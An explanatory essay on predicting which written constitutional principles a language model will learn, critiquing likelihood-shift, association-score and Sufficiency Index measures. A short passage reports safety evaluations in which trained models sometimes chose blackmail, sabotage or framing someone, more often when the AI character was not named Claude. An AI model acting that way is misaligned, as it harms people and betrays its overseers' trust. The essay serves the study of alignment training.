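# Predicting which written norms a language model can learn before training it on them

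## How a written norm enters training, and what a prediction would have to predict

A constitution is a set of written norms that a developer uses to train a language model. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the one for Anthropic's Claude models, defined it minimally in a talk at Yale Law School as a description of the values and behaviour intended for an AI system. OpenAI calls its document a model spec, and "specification" means the same thing. Each norm is called a principle and is usually a sentence or two long. A developer who has written a principle does not yet know whether training will make the model follow it.

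Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*. They trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers using about ten principles and no human labels for harm. Training of this kind had typically taken tens of thousands of human judgements. They wrote that they had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and that such a small amount of text deserved careful study.

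In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. The company argued that a model needs those reasons to handle unforeseen situations, though it kept fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours. Measuring one short principle at a time suits the older lists and the fixed rules better than a long explanatory document.

### An example: the ABC's rule on misleading the audience

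The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the country's public broadcaster, holds its journalists to this rule: "Do not present factual content in a way that will materially mislead the audience." Researchers at the ABC have also used the rule to train a language model. In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) took nine of the ABC's editorial principles, including this one, and had a language model write opposites, called contrast principles, for comparison. For this rule, the model wrote "Present factual content in a way that deliberately misleads the audience."

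People have also had difficulty applying the rule, and their difficulties give some idea of what a model has to learn. *Investigation report no. BI-631* (2022) sets out the two-step test used by the media regulator, ACMA. ACMA first decides whether the content was factual and, if it was, whether its presentation misled viewers to a significant extent. The case concerned a 2021 programme which correctly reported that two Fox News presenters had appeared at a Trump rally, but left out Fox's public statement censuring them. ACMA found that the programme breached the rule on misleading the audience but not the separate rule on accuracy. The ABC had argued that it had no obligation to include an old press statement.

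So a response can break this rule even if every sentence in it is true, and no list of forbidden words will catch the violation. Informed readers also disagree about particular cases. Monica Attard of the University of Technology Sydney (2026) described a complaint about the accuracy of a later programme, in which the ABC's own ombudsman found no breach but the regulator found one. Any score for how well a model obeys such a rule will reflect some of that disagreement.

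### Probabilities and likelihood

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up a response gives the probability of the whole response. The product is tiny for any text of normal length, so researchers take logarithms, average over the tokens and reverse the sign. For a response y of n tokens, a prompt x and a principle c placed in that prompt, the result is the negative log-likelihood per token:

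NLL(y | x, c) = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(yₜ | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a response probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These correspond to 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 1.5 bits per token. A lower average means a more probable response.

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can compute this number for a response that somebody else wrote, without any training, both with and without the principle in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of training, directly lowers the same number by adjusting the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make a chosen set of responses more probable.

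### Four routes from the text to the weights

A written principle can affect a model's weights only by changing which responses training makes more probable. Developers have four main ways of using a principle to do this.

One way to use a written norm in training is to give it to a judge model, a language model that compares responses. Bai and colleagues sampled two responses for each of many prompts written to provoke harmful answers, then asked the judge in a multiple-choice question which response was better according to a principle. The norm has to be worded so that the judge can use it to compare responses. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual conversion, which turns a general rule about not sharing personal data into "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information". The ABC's rule would become something like "Choose the response that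 is less likely to mislead the reader".

The judge's picks then feed preference training. A second network, the preference model, learns to give each response a score r. In the standard form, it estimates the chance that response A beats response B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and training widens the gap in favour of whichever response the judge picked. The preference model's score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the language model produces responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Other algorithms, such as direct preference optimization, leave out the separate network and raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In both versions the principle reaches the model only through the record of which response won. If neither response in a pair misleads anybody, a judge forced to choose will still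 choose, and its pick may reflect length or tone.

Critique and revision works on a single response. When Bai and colleagues asked a model for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They told the model to identify what was harmful in its answer and then rewrite the answer to remove it, and the new version advised against the intrusion. They repeated the cycle with randomly drawn principles and fine-tuned a model on the final revisions. In this method, a principle affects training only to the extent that the model can use it to edit a response.

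A recent version of this procedure gives some indication of how much the text contributes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude answer users who faced ethical dilemmas, then gave it the relevant section of the constitution and had it rewrite each answer. They tested the trained models in scenarios that offered chances for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of these scenarios, compared with 19% for models trained without the rewriting step.

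The principle can also be in the prompt while the model generates its training responses. Seneque and colleagues placed one randomly chosen ABC principle above each training question and left it there throughout. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues sampled responses with an instruction about ethical conduct in the prompt, then deleted the instruction before training on them. Deleting the instruction teaches the model to respond that way unasked, whereas leaving it in teaches the model how to respond when the instruction is present. Training on responses that a judge model had only checked for good conduct cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while training on responses sampled under the best instruction cut it to about 3%.

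Finally, a principle can serve as a pass-or-fail criterion in a reward. A judge model reads one response and the principle, and returns 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if it does not. Reinforcement learning of the group-based kind turns these verdicts into a training signal by sampling several responses to the same prompt, called rollouts, and comparing each reward with the group's average:

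Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

Here Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts, and Aᵢ, the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes that rollout's probability up or down. If three of four rollouts pass, the average reward is 0.75, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +0.25 and the failing one gets −0.75. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the principle has no effect on training for that prompt.

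Seneque and colleagues used this method, known as GRPO, with four rollouts per prompt. They also divided each advantage by the group's standard deviation and capped how far one update could move the model. Their pass-or-fail criterion was a formatting rule that the reasoning and the answer had to be between the right tags, which a few lines of code can check. A norm about misleading people needs a judge model instead, and any errors the judge makes affect the reward.

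Developers combine these routes, and some now also train the model on ordinary-looking documents that discuss the norms, before it learns to hold conversations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls this alignment midtraining and varies the amount of this training from one million to one billion tokens.

A principle may work well by one training route and badly by another. For example, a judge could reliably compare pairs of responses under the ABC's rule even though all the model's own rollouts pass it. The rule would then work for preference training but have no effect as a pass-or-fail reward. A forecast is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the route.

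### What the starting model already knows

"Before training" has to mean before training on the principle in question. The starting model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and has usually been trained to follow instructions. Carlsmith argues that such models already understand moral common sense and the meaning of ordinary words, so a constitution need not define everything. The ABC publishes its editorial policies, and the starting model's training data quite possibly included them, or at least a good deal of writing about the same ideas.

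Training, then, largely changes how readily a model acts on a norm it can already recognise. This makes measurements on the starting model hard to interpret. If placing the ABC's rule in the prompt barely changes the model's answers, the model may be unable to connect the rule with the question, or it may already have been answering without misleading anyone. These two cases call for opposite decisions about whether to train on the rule, and the measurement alone cannot distinguish them.

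Earlier learning also affects a model's behavior in situations that later training barely covers. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a fictional scenario when the AI character wasn't named Claude. They suspect that Claude's safety training didn't cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in stories.

### Three things "learned" can mean

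Most developers would take learning a principle to mean adherence, where the trained model's responses to new questions satisfy the principle even though it is no longer in the prompt. To test this for the ABC's rule, a developer would ask the trained model about contested events and check whether its answers leave out context that would change a reader's conclusion.

Being able to recite a rule is weaker evidence that a model has learned it. Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model trained on documents about a constitution might memorise the text without acting on it. Their experimental models that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

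Learning a norm could also mean that a model's scores on outside benchmarks change, and this is the meaning for which Seneque and colleagues have results. They trained models with the ABC's principles on general reasoning questions far from journalism, then tested them on graduate-level science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular falsehoods. Their closest measure of adherence was a proxy based on how well one could match a response to the principle it was generated under. Benchmark scores and adherence to the norm can easily diverge. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, one of their trained models replied "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as correct. The reply misleads nobody, but it doesn't inform an audience as a broadcaster should.

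The remaining meaning is a steady training run, in which rewards do not swing wildly and updates to the weights stay moderate. Steadiness saves money and avoids failed runs, but it is not evidence that the model learned anything. One of the comparison runs in *ENIGMA* used only the formatting reward. At step 2,000, the spread of its rewards and the size of its updates were both 0.00, so the model had nothing left to learn from.

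### Why forecasts are wanted, and what they would use

Kyrychenko and colleagues say that little is known about the effect of any single principle or its framing because each variant requires training a separate model, which is slow and expensive. Testing each of their 185 initial candidate principles in a positive and a negative wording would take 370 training runs. Testing combinations would take many more, since even the ABC's nine principles form 511 possible sets.

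Measurements without training are far cheaper. Kyrychenko and colleagues applied all 185 principles to 1,800 conversations with a fairly small judge model, which came to 333,000 separate judgements and no training runs. The resulting numbers are diagnostics, quantities computed for a principle before any training on it. They fall into a few families:

- Likelihood measures record how much more probable a given response becomes when the principle is in the prompt, and whether a contrast principle raises it just as much.
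- Association scores record how well one can match a response to its own principle among several, and the Sufficiency Index that Seneque and colleagues proposed combines such a score with the likelihood measures.
- Elicitation strength is how often the starting model shows the wanted behaviour when an instruction in the prompt calls for it.
- Judge-based measures record how often a judge model applying the principle picks the response that people preferred, and whether different judge models reach the same verdicts.
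- Item statistics, which psychologists developed for choosing test questions, describe how rarely responses satisfy a principle and how sharply it separates better responses from worse ones, including rollouts from the same model.

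## Likelihood shift and separation from the opposite principle

The simplest diagnostic is the likelihood shift, which is a response's negative log-likelihood per token (NLL) without the principle in the prompt minus its NLL with the principle there:

ΔNLL = NLL(y | x) − NLL(y | x, c)

A positive shift means that the principle made the response more probable.

In the earlier example, a four-token response averaged 1.5 bits per token. If adding the principle raises the probability of the second token from 1/4 to 1/2 and changes nothing else, the average falls to 1.25 bits, so the shift is 0.25 bits per token.

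Researchers often convert the shift into a change in perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the NLL, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty at each step. The ratio of the new perplexity to the old one is 2^(−ΔNLL). In the example, perplexity falls 16%, from 2.83 to 2.38.

Small shifts per token add up over a long response. The four-token response gains one bit in total, which doubles its probability. A 200-token response with a shift of 0.123 bits per token gains 24.6 bits and becomes about 25 million times more probable. Almost any change to a prompt will alter the probability of a long response by a large factor, so this increase is not strong evidence that the principle matters.

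### Editorial principles and reasoning problems

Seneque and colleagues measured the shift for the ABC's nine editorial principles before training any models. They took 1,000 questions from the CoT-Collection, a public set of reasoning tasks with worked solutions, put an editorial principle in the prompt with each question, and computed how much more probable the reference solution became. They tested two sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The median shift was 0.123 bits per token on the one-billion-parameter model, which lowers perplexity by 8.2%, and 0.0575 bits, or 3.9%, on the four-billion-parameter model.

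They deliberately chose problems far from journalism so that the principles and solutions would share few words, and they expected small shifts. This choice rules out the trivial explanation that the model was simply copying vocabulary from the principle, but it also removes most of the reasons the principle should matter. For example, the ABC's rule on misleading the audience doesn't help predict whether the next number in an arithmetic solution is 12 or 15.

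Yet the solutions did become easier to predict, perhaps because an official-sounding instruction pushes the model towards the formal, complete style of worked solutions. Words like "accurate" and "facts" may do the same. Adding any text at all may also have an effect, depending on the comparison prompt, which the paper describes only as having no principle or a neutral one. None of these effects would show that the model had connected a norm about journalism with its own conduct.

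The difference between the two models is also hard to interpret. The larger model may have predicted the solutions better to begin with, or it may be better at ignoring irrelevant instructions, and neither would mean that it learns the principles less readily.

Two controls would help to isolate the content of a principle:

- Irrelevant text: a rule of the same length and tone on another subject, such as a library's rule about returning books. Subtracting its shift removes the effect of having any official-sounding instruction in the prompt.
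- Shuffled text: the principle's own words in random order. Subtracting its shift removes the effect of vocabulary and length, and leaves what depends on the words forming a statement.

If the library rule produced a shift of 0.10 bits, only 0.023 of the 0.123 bits could come from the editorial content. Seneque and colleagues report neither control. Even with both controls, a shift on a single response would not show that the principle favours good responses over bad ones, because the principle might also make a misleading answer more probable. Comparing shifts on matched pairs of responses, one that obeys the principle and one that breaks it, deals with that problem.

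### Wanted principles against contrast principles

The nearest thing to a control in the study is the set of nine contrast principles. Each of the eighteen principles has its own likelihood shift, and the AUC summarises how well the shifts separate the two sets. Writing s⁺ for the shift of a randomly drawn wanted principle and s⁻ for that of a randomly drawn contrast principle,

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

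The separation score is the share of pairs, across all pairs of a wanted and a contrast principle, in which the wanted principle has the larger likelihood shift. A score of 1 means the wanted principle has the larger shift in every pair, 0.5 means no separation, and 0 means the contrast principle has the larger shift in every pair.

Seneque and colleagues report an AUC of 0.074 on the smaller model and 0.148 on the larger one. Pairing each of nine principles with each of nine contrast principles gives 81 pairs, so the principle raised the likelihood of the correct solutions more than the contrast principle did in six pairs on the smaller model and twelve on the larger. On the smaller model, the contrast principle raised it more in 75 of the 81 pairs. Instructions such as "Yield editorial control to outside interests" generally helped the model predict a worked solution more than instructions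 to be accurate and impartial did.

This makes the 0.123 bits weaker evidence about the norms themselves. Seneque and colleagues call such contrast principles "leaky" and suggest that the reference text contains the correct answer, which even a bad instruction can make more likely. That would explain why contrast principles do as well as the wanted ones, but not why they do better.

Length is one possible reason. Eight of the nine contrast principles are shorter than the principle they reverse, and the ninth is the same length. They average about 8 words, compared with 11 for the wanted principles. A short irrelevant instruction may affect the model less than a long one. Two of the wanted principles also name the ABC, which is irrelevant to a reasoning problem, but that could account for only those two of the nine.

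The researchers then had a language model write a new set of contrast principles, asking for little shared wording and an emphasis on procedure. With the wanted principles unchanged, the AUC rose to 0.272 on the smaller model and 0.356 on the larger, so it depends on the contrast principles as much as on the wanted ones. The new contrast principles average about 13 words, which makes them longer than the wanted ones and may partly explain the improvement. One of them reads "Paraphrase technical results without numbers and avoid linking to underlying methodology." An instruction to leave out numbers could well make a worked arithmetic solution less probable, but that has little to do with whether the model understands the ABC's standards.

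How much of this could be chance? If both sets of shifts came from the same distribution, the AUC would average 0.5, and for n wanted and m contrast principles its standard deviation would be

√[(n + m + 1) / (12nm)] = √(19/972) ≈ 0.14

So chance alone would often produce values between about 0.22 and 0.78. The original values of 0.074 and 0.148 are about 3.0 and 2.5 standard deviations below 0.5, too far to dismiss easily as chance. After rewriting, the values of 0.272 and 0.356 are 1.6 and 1.0 standard deviations below, and neither is clearly different from no separation. (0.356 is not an exact multiple of 1/81. The nearest count, 29 pairs, gives 0.358.) Rewriting therefore took the principles from separation in the wrong direction to roughly no separation.

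The two models are not independent tests either, because both use the same eighteen sentences. A larger set of principles would help more than a second model. With 30 on each side, the standard deviation falls to about 0.075 and an AUC of 0.65 would be two standard deviations above chance, but many constitutions have fewer than 30 principles.

### Matching responses to principles

The likelihood shift is computed for one principle at a time. An association score measures whether the model's probabilities indicate which of several principles a response belongs to.

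Suppose a model answers the same question about a proposed dam three times, each time with a different principle in its prompt. Principle A forbids misrepresenting any perspective, B asks for a diversity of perspectives, and C asks for accurate facts in context. The model then computes the likelihood of each response under each principle. The numbers below are invented, and they are relative likelihoods because the true ones would be very small.

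| | Principle A | Principle B | Principle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response written under A | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Response written under B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Response written under C | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The row score takes one response and asks which principle it came from. In the top row, the response's own principle has 6 of the 8 units, a share of 0.75. The shares in the other two rows are 4/8 and 24/48, both 0.5. With K other principles in the table and N responses, the score is

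row score = log₂(K + 1) + (1/N) Σ log₂(own principle's share of the row)

Here K is 2, log₂ 3 is 1.585, and the three logarithms average −0.805, which gives a row score of 0.78 bits. If every entry in a row were equal, each share would be 1/3 and the score would be zero. No share can exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed log₂(K + 1), which is 1.585 bits here. The score can fall below zero when the model assigns responses to the wrong principles.

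The column score measures how well the likelihoods under one principle identify the response written for it. That response has 6 of the 20 units under principle A, 4 of 17 under B and 24 of 27 under C, so the same formula gives a column score of only 0.25 bits. The response written under C causes most of the difference. It gets a larger share than the correct response in columns A and B, possibly because it is a short, bland answer to which the model assigns a high probability whatever the prompt.

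As the table shows, a gap between the row and column scores can appear because one response is generally more probable than the others. Seneque and colleagues interpret a row score well above the column score as a sign of surface compliance, where a response carries some trace of its principle without being closely tied to it, and this may sometimes be right.

Seneque and colleagues use the average log-likelihood per token in these comparisons, which keeps long responses from dominating but also shrinks the differences. Suppose a 100-token response is more probable under its own principle by 0.1 bits per token. Over the whole response, the probability ratio is about 1,000 to 1, and the row score would be nearly at its maximum. With per-token averages, the ratio is 1.07 to 1 and the score is close to zero. Scores computed in these two ways are therefore not comparable.

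### What the score says about mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(Y; C | X) is the number of bits that knowing the principle C provides about the response Y when the question X is already known. It is zero if the model answers the same way under every principle.

Computing the mutual information exactly would mean averaging over every possible response. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved that a contrastive score of this kind is, on average, a lower bound on it. Most applications have to train an extra network to judge how well two things match, but a language model already supplies the probability of a response given a prompt. Poole and colleagues showed that the score can use such a known probability directly.

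They also derived an upper bound that needs no further measurements. To compute it, one compares a response's likelihood under its own principle with the average over the other principles, rather than over all of them. In the dam example the ratios are 6/1, 4/2 and 24/12, and their logarithms average 1.53 bits. If many tables gave the same averages, the true value would lie between 0.78 and 1.53 bits. A developer who reported both numbers would show how loose the estimate is.

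These guarantees hold only if each principle in the table is an independent draw from the distribution of principles in use, and each response comes from the model under the principle paired with it. Seneque and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their row score is a valid bound only if the competing principles come from the true distribution for that question. They drew the competing principles uniformly from the wanted set and call the result a diagnostic, but elsewhere they describe the scores as valid lower bounds.

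The measurements made before training have a more serious problem, because they used reference solutions that existed before anybody paired them with a principle. If the pairing ignored the solutions' content, principle and solution are independent given the question, so the true mutual information is zero and a valid lower bound should average zero or less. But the reported scores for the wanted principles were 1.40 bits on the smaller model and 1.43 bits on the larger.

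If the pairing was arbitrary, something else must have produced those scores. In the tables that Seneque and colleagues built for their training loss, both the question and the principle change from one column to the next. If they used the same layout here, matching a solution to its own question would be easy, and the score would be high regardless of the principles' content. However, this would not explain why the first set of contrast principles scored lower, at 0.62 and 1.07 bits, or why the rewritten set scored 0.00 on both models. Recomputing the scores with the question held fixed would show whether the changing questions produced the high scores.

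The paper also reports a "diagonal margin" of 6.39 for the wanted principles and 3.97 for the first contrast set on the smaller model. These values cannot be bounds of the kind described above, because even with all nine principles as candidates, the ceiling would be log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits.

Even below its ceiling, the score understates the association. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue against treating it as an estimate of mutual information. They prove that when the true value is 2 bits, the score can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates, even though the ceiling is then 2 bits, and at most 1.93 with 64. Their formula gives exactly 1 bit for three candidates. So a developer who compares two constitutions by association score has to use the same number of candidates for both, or the one with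 more candidates will tend to look better.

Ryu and colleagues also built a more accurate estimator of mutual information, but it did not improve the representations that networks learned in their image experiments. A poor estimate can therefore still be useful as a training signal, which is how the association score was first used.

### SAMI: training on the association score

The row and column scores come from SAMI, a training method that Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*. They hypothesized that a pretrained model already has a weak statistical connection between a written principle and the behaviour it describes, and that training can strengthen this connection without human labels or a judge.

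A language model first writes principles and their opposites, and the researchers sample constitutions from both. The model to be trained answers each question once under each constitution. The researchers put its likelihoods in a table like the one above, and training adjusts the weights to increase the diagonal entries relative to the other entries in their rows and columns. Most experiments had three rounds of training, with only two, four and six updates respectively.

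Fränken and colleagues published the association bound for each starting model along with the results after training. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's responses fitted the constitution better than the starting model's.

| Starting model and task | Bound before training | Win rate after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, requests for help | 1.27 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, potentially harmful requests | 1.91 | 77% |
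| Mistral-7B, summaries | 0.10 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, summaries | 0.19 | 63% |

The bound before training does not predict the gain in any obvious way. Mistral-7B improved more on summaries, where it started from 0.10, than on requests for help, where it started from 1.27. Four cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they differ in task and model. Fränken and colleagues attribute Mixtral's smaller gain to its being harder to beat. Their results give little reason to use the bound as a forecast, though they did not test it as one.

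The SAMI paper says the method needs a weak initial connection between a principle and the model's responses. This suggests using the score as a minimum requirement instead of a ranking. If a principle has no measurable association with the responses, SAMI has nothing to strengthen. Above that minimum, a higher score may not mean a better result.

In a further experiment, Llama-3-70B was trained on fifteen principles for writing summaries, including one about talking like a pirate, with five held back. Its win rate was 60% on the principles used in training and 63% on the five it had not seen. When the model reasoned before answering, the rates were 68% and 67%. Training on some principles evidently improved how the model followed others, which complicates any forecast made one principle at a time. The constitution was still in the prompt during these tests, so the results show how well the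 model follows a stated principle, not whether it keeps following it once the principle is removed.

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) later tested SAMI on more varied tasks and found a modest advantage. GPT-4 rated the SAMI model as following the constitution better than an ordinary fine-tuned model 58.15% of the time, and better than a model trained by direct preference optimization 57.50% of the time. A stronger, instruction-tuned model generated the training responses.

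A high association score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Any feature that identifies the principle raises the score, so a response that merely repeated the principle's wording could score very well. Matching a response to a harmful principle raises the score as much as matching one to a wanted principle. Fränken and colleagues warn that models trained too much on the score produce gibberish.

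### Surprising text spreads further

There is no firm evidence that any of the measurements above predicts what training does. Two studies outside the research on constitutions link a measurement on the starting model to the outcome of training, but for facts and grammar rather than norms.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied what happens when a model learns one new text. They wrote 1,320 short texts, each built around one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician". One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. They inserted a single text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training, testing each text separately, and then checked whether the keyword had spread to unrelated sentences on the same theme. After learning the text about joy, a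 model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "vermilion".

They call this spread priming, and measured it as the keyword's probability in the unrelated sentences after training divided by its probability there before training. Of the eight measurements they tried before training, the probability the model gave the keyword in the training text best predicted priming. The lower that probability was, the more the keyword spread, and priming occurred mostly when it was below about one in a thousand. The pattern held for three families of models, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and appeared after as few as three presentations of the text.

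The relationship held within each group of 110 texts that shared a keyword. The keyword's starting probability in the unrelated sentences was the same for every text in a group, so the relationship there was not an artefact of rare words having more room to become common. Sun and colleagues also tested the relationship by rewriting the 48 texts that had spread most, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword less surprising. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the Gemma and Llama models, while the models still learned the original text. The rewriting also added material, but it reduced priming more than two other ways of expanding the text did. The researchers could not explain the mechanism.

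This suggests measuring how improbable a principle's key words are under the starting model, particularly when developers train on documents that discuss the norms. If norms behave like these facts, improbable wording would affect more of the model's behaviour, including behaviour the developer never meant to change, and more predictable wording would limit this effect. But norms may not behave this way. Sun and colleagues measured the spread of a word, which was a fault in their setting. A model could spread the word "perspectives" to every answer without treating any perspective more fairly.

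The study also gives a reason for caution about the likelihood shift. The relationship between the keyword's probability and its spread was much weaker when the researchers put each text in the prompt instead of training on it. The likelihood shift measures a principle's effect in the prompt, which may therefore differ from the effect of training on it.

### Easy features win

Whether a model learns a norm also depends on what else distinguishes the good training examples from the bad ones. If the responses a judge prefers are both less misleading and longer, the model could learn either to avoid misleading people or to write more. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) studied this kind of competition between features in the language models of the time.

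The researchers fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In each of 20 datasets, a target feature, such as agreement between subject and verb, determined the right answer. A rival feature, such as the sentence's length, usually occurred with the target. They then added examples in which the rival appeared without the target, and found the smallest proportion of such examples that made the model rely on the target almost perfectly.

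Before fine-tuning, they used description length to measure how easily a classifier could extract each feature. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who has the model's representation of each sentence. To calculate it, one trains a classifier on the labels sent so far, uses it to predict the next batch, and adds up the bits needed to encode the correct labels given its predictions. An easily extracted feature has a short description because the classifier soon stops making mistakes.

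The easier the target was to extract relative to its rival, the fewer corrective examples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In most cases, the relative difficulty of the two features predicted the outcome better than the difficulty of either one alone. When the target was the easier feature, models learned it even from data in which the rival always accompanied it. When it was much harder, the rival could keep models from learning it, although the same models could learn it perfectly well in isolation. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show the relationship to be causal.

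To apply this to the ABC's rule, a developer would label a sample of responses as misleading or not and as long or short, then measure how easily a classifier can extract each distinction from the starting model. If length is far easier to extract, the developer should expect the model to learn length unless the training data include long responses that mislead and short ones that do not. This takes more work than computing a likelihood shift, because it needs labelled examples and several small classifiers, and the developer has to think of the right competing distinction to test. But it takes the training data into account, unlike a score computed from the principle's text and unrelated reference answers.

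## Does the Sufficiency Index predict training results?

The Sufficiency Index combines the likelihood shift, the association margin and the separation into one number for a set of principles. Seneque and colleagues proposed using it to choose principles before training, then trained models on one set with a low index and one with a high index. They concluded that the index predicts steadier training and better benchmark results.

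### How the index is calculated

The published formula is

SI = 0.6 z_bits + 0.3 z_MI + 0.1 z_sep

where the three terms stand for the likelihood shift, the association margin and the separation. The letter z denotes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value lies above or below the average of some reference group. Converting to z-scores would put the three measurements on a common scale, so that a weight of 0.6 really would count for twice as much as a weight of 0.3.

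The published values come from raw numbers instead. On the one-billion-parameter Gemma model with the first set of contrast principles, the likelihood shift is 0.123 bits. The association margin is 6.39 for the wanted principles minus 3.97 for the contrast principles, which is 2.42. The separation is the AUC rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so an AUC of 0.074 becomes 2 × 0.074 − 1 = −0.852. Then

0.6 × 0.123 + 0.3 × 2.42 + 0.1 × (−0.852) = 0.715

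which is exactly the published index. The same sum reproduces the other three published values.

| Model and contrast set | Shift term | Margin term | Separation term | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, first set | 0.074 | 0.726 | −0.085 | 0.715 |
| 1B, rewritten set | 0.074 | 1.931 | −0.046 | 1.959 |
| 4B, first set | 0.034 | 0.618 | −0.070 | 0.582 |
| 4B, rewritten set | 0.034 | 1.951 | −0.029 | 1.956 |

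The likelihood shift has the largest weight but almost no influence on the index. To contribute as much as the association margin does in the second row, a principle would have to save 3.2 bits per token, which would cut perplexity by 89%. In practice, the index is the association margin multiplied by 0.3, with small corrections. Seneque and colleagues acknowledge that the association measure drives the rise in the index, but they don't mention that it has so much influence because the index uses raw values.

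Real z-scores would require a reference group of many constitutions. With only two, the higher value always gets +1 and the lower −1, however far apart they are. The rewritten set would score +0.4 and the first set −0.4, because the likelihood shift is the same in both and contributes nothing to either score. Without a reference group, nobody can say whether a rise from 0.715 to 1.959 is large.

The margin is also hard to reproduce. The paper's only formula for the diagonal statistic averages the logarithms of shares. A share cannot exceed 1, so this average cannot exceed zero, and the published 6.39 must come from some other calculation.

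### Two sets of opposites for one constitution

The "low" and "high" sets contain the same nine ABC principles, word for word. They differ only in the contrast principles, which in shortened form are:

| First set (index 0.715) | Rewritten set (index 1.959) |
|---|---|
| Give up independence for outside gain | Publish claims without contacting primary sources |
| Hand editorial control to outsiders | Treat anonymous social media posts as enough evidence |
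| Let bias sway editorial decisions | Let one expert represent a field and omit dissenters |
| Present information without checking it | Pick quotes to fit an angle chosen in advance |
| Mislead the audience on purpose | Summarise reports without reading the originals |
| Report with clear bias | Paraphrase technical results without numbers |
| Give only one perspective | Open with sensational framing and delay the caveats |
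| Misrepresent perspectives on purpose | Put rebuttals where attention has probably lapsed |
| Favour one perspective unduly | Let sponsors approve changes to how they appear |

On the smaller model, the margin of the contrast principles fell from 3.97 to about zero after the rewriting. This fall accounted for 97% of the rise in the index, and better separation accounted for the rest. The scores of the wanted principles did not change.

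A developer could presumably raise the index of any constitution in the same way, by finding opposites with a weaker connection to the reference text. Comparing the index of two constitutions therefore makes sense only if somebody writes the opposites for both by the same procedure. Even then, one constitution may score higher only because its opposites happen to have a weaker connection to the reference text.

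The rewriting also made the comparison easier, which may matter. The first set reverses the ABC's principles one by one, so telling a principle from its opposite depends on recognizing which conduct each one calls for. Most of the rewritten rules concern sourcing and how a story is arranged, and only the one about sponsors deals with independence. A model could use topic alone to distinguish "Do not misrepresent any perspective" from a rule about leaving out numbers, even if it didn't detect that the first forbids something. One argument for the rewriting, though, is that plain opposites share so many words with the originals that a model's probabilities may barely differ between them, and contrastive training needs some difference.

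### The training runs

Seneque and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter Gemma model for 2,000 steps in each condition, on a single GPU. They trained only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. The questions came from a sample of 20,000 from the CoT-Collection. The main reward was the pass-or-fail check on formatting tags, which did not depend on whether the answer was correct or whether the response followed the ABC principle in the prompt.

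Their full method, ENIGMA, adds three components to this reward:

- An association loss, adapted from SAMI, adjusts the weights so that each response becomes more probable under its own prompt than under the other prompts in the batch.
- An association bonus gives extra reward to a response that is more probable under its own principle than under two others. The software adjusts the bonus to make up about 20% of the total reward.
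- A movement penalty discourages the model's internal representations from drifting away from those of the starting model.

The bonus has more influence than its size suggests. When all four responses to a question have the right format, the bonus breaks the tie. This version of GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so even tiny differences produce full-sized updates. Bonuses of 0.050, 0.051, 0.052 and 0.053 would produce updates as large as bonuses of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

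Two comparison runs left out all three components. One used only the format reward, and the other added random noise to that reward in place of the association bonus. Both kept an ABC principle in each prompt.

After training, the researchers tested every model on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They report proportions, which convert to these counts:

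| Run | Index | GPQA correct | TruthfulQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 61 (13.6%) | 311 (38.1%) |
| Format reward only | – | 63 (14.1%) | 295 (36.1%) |
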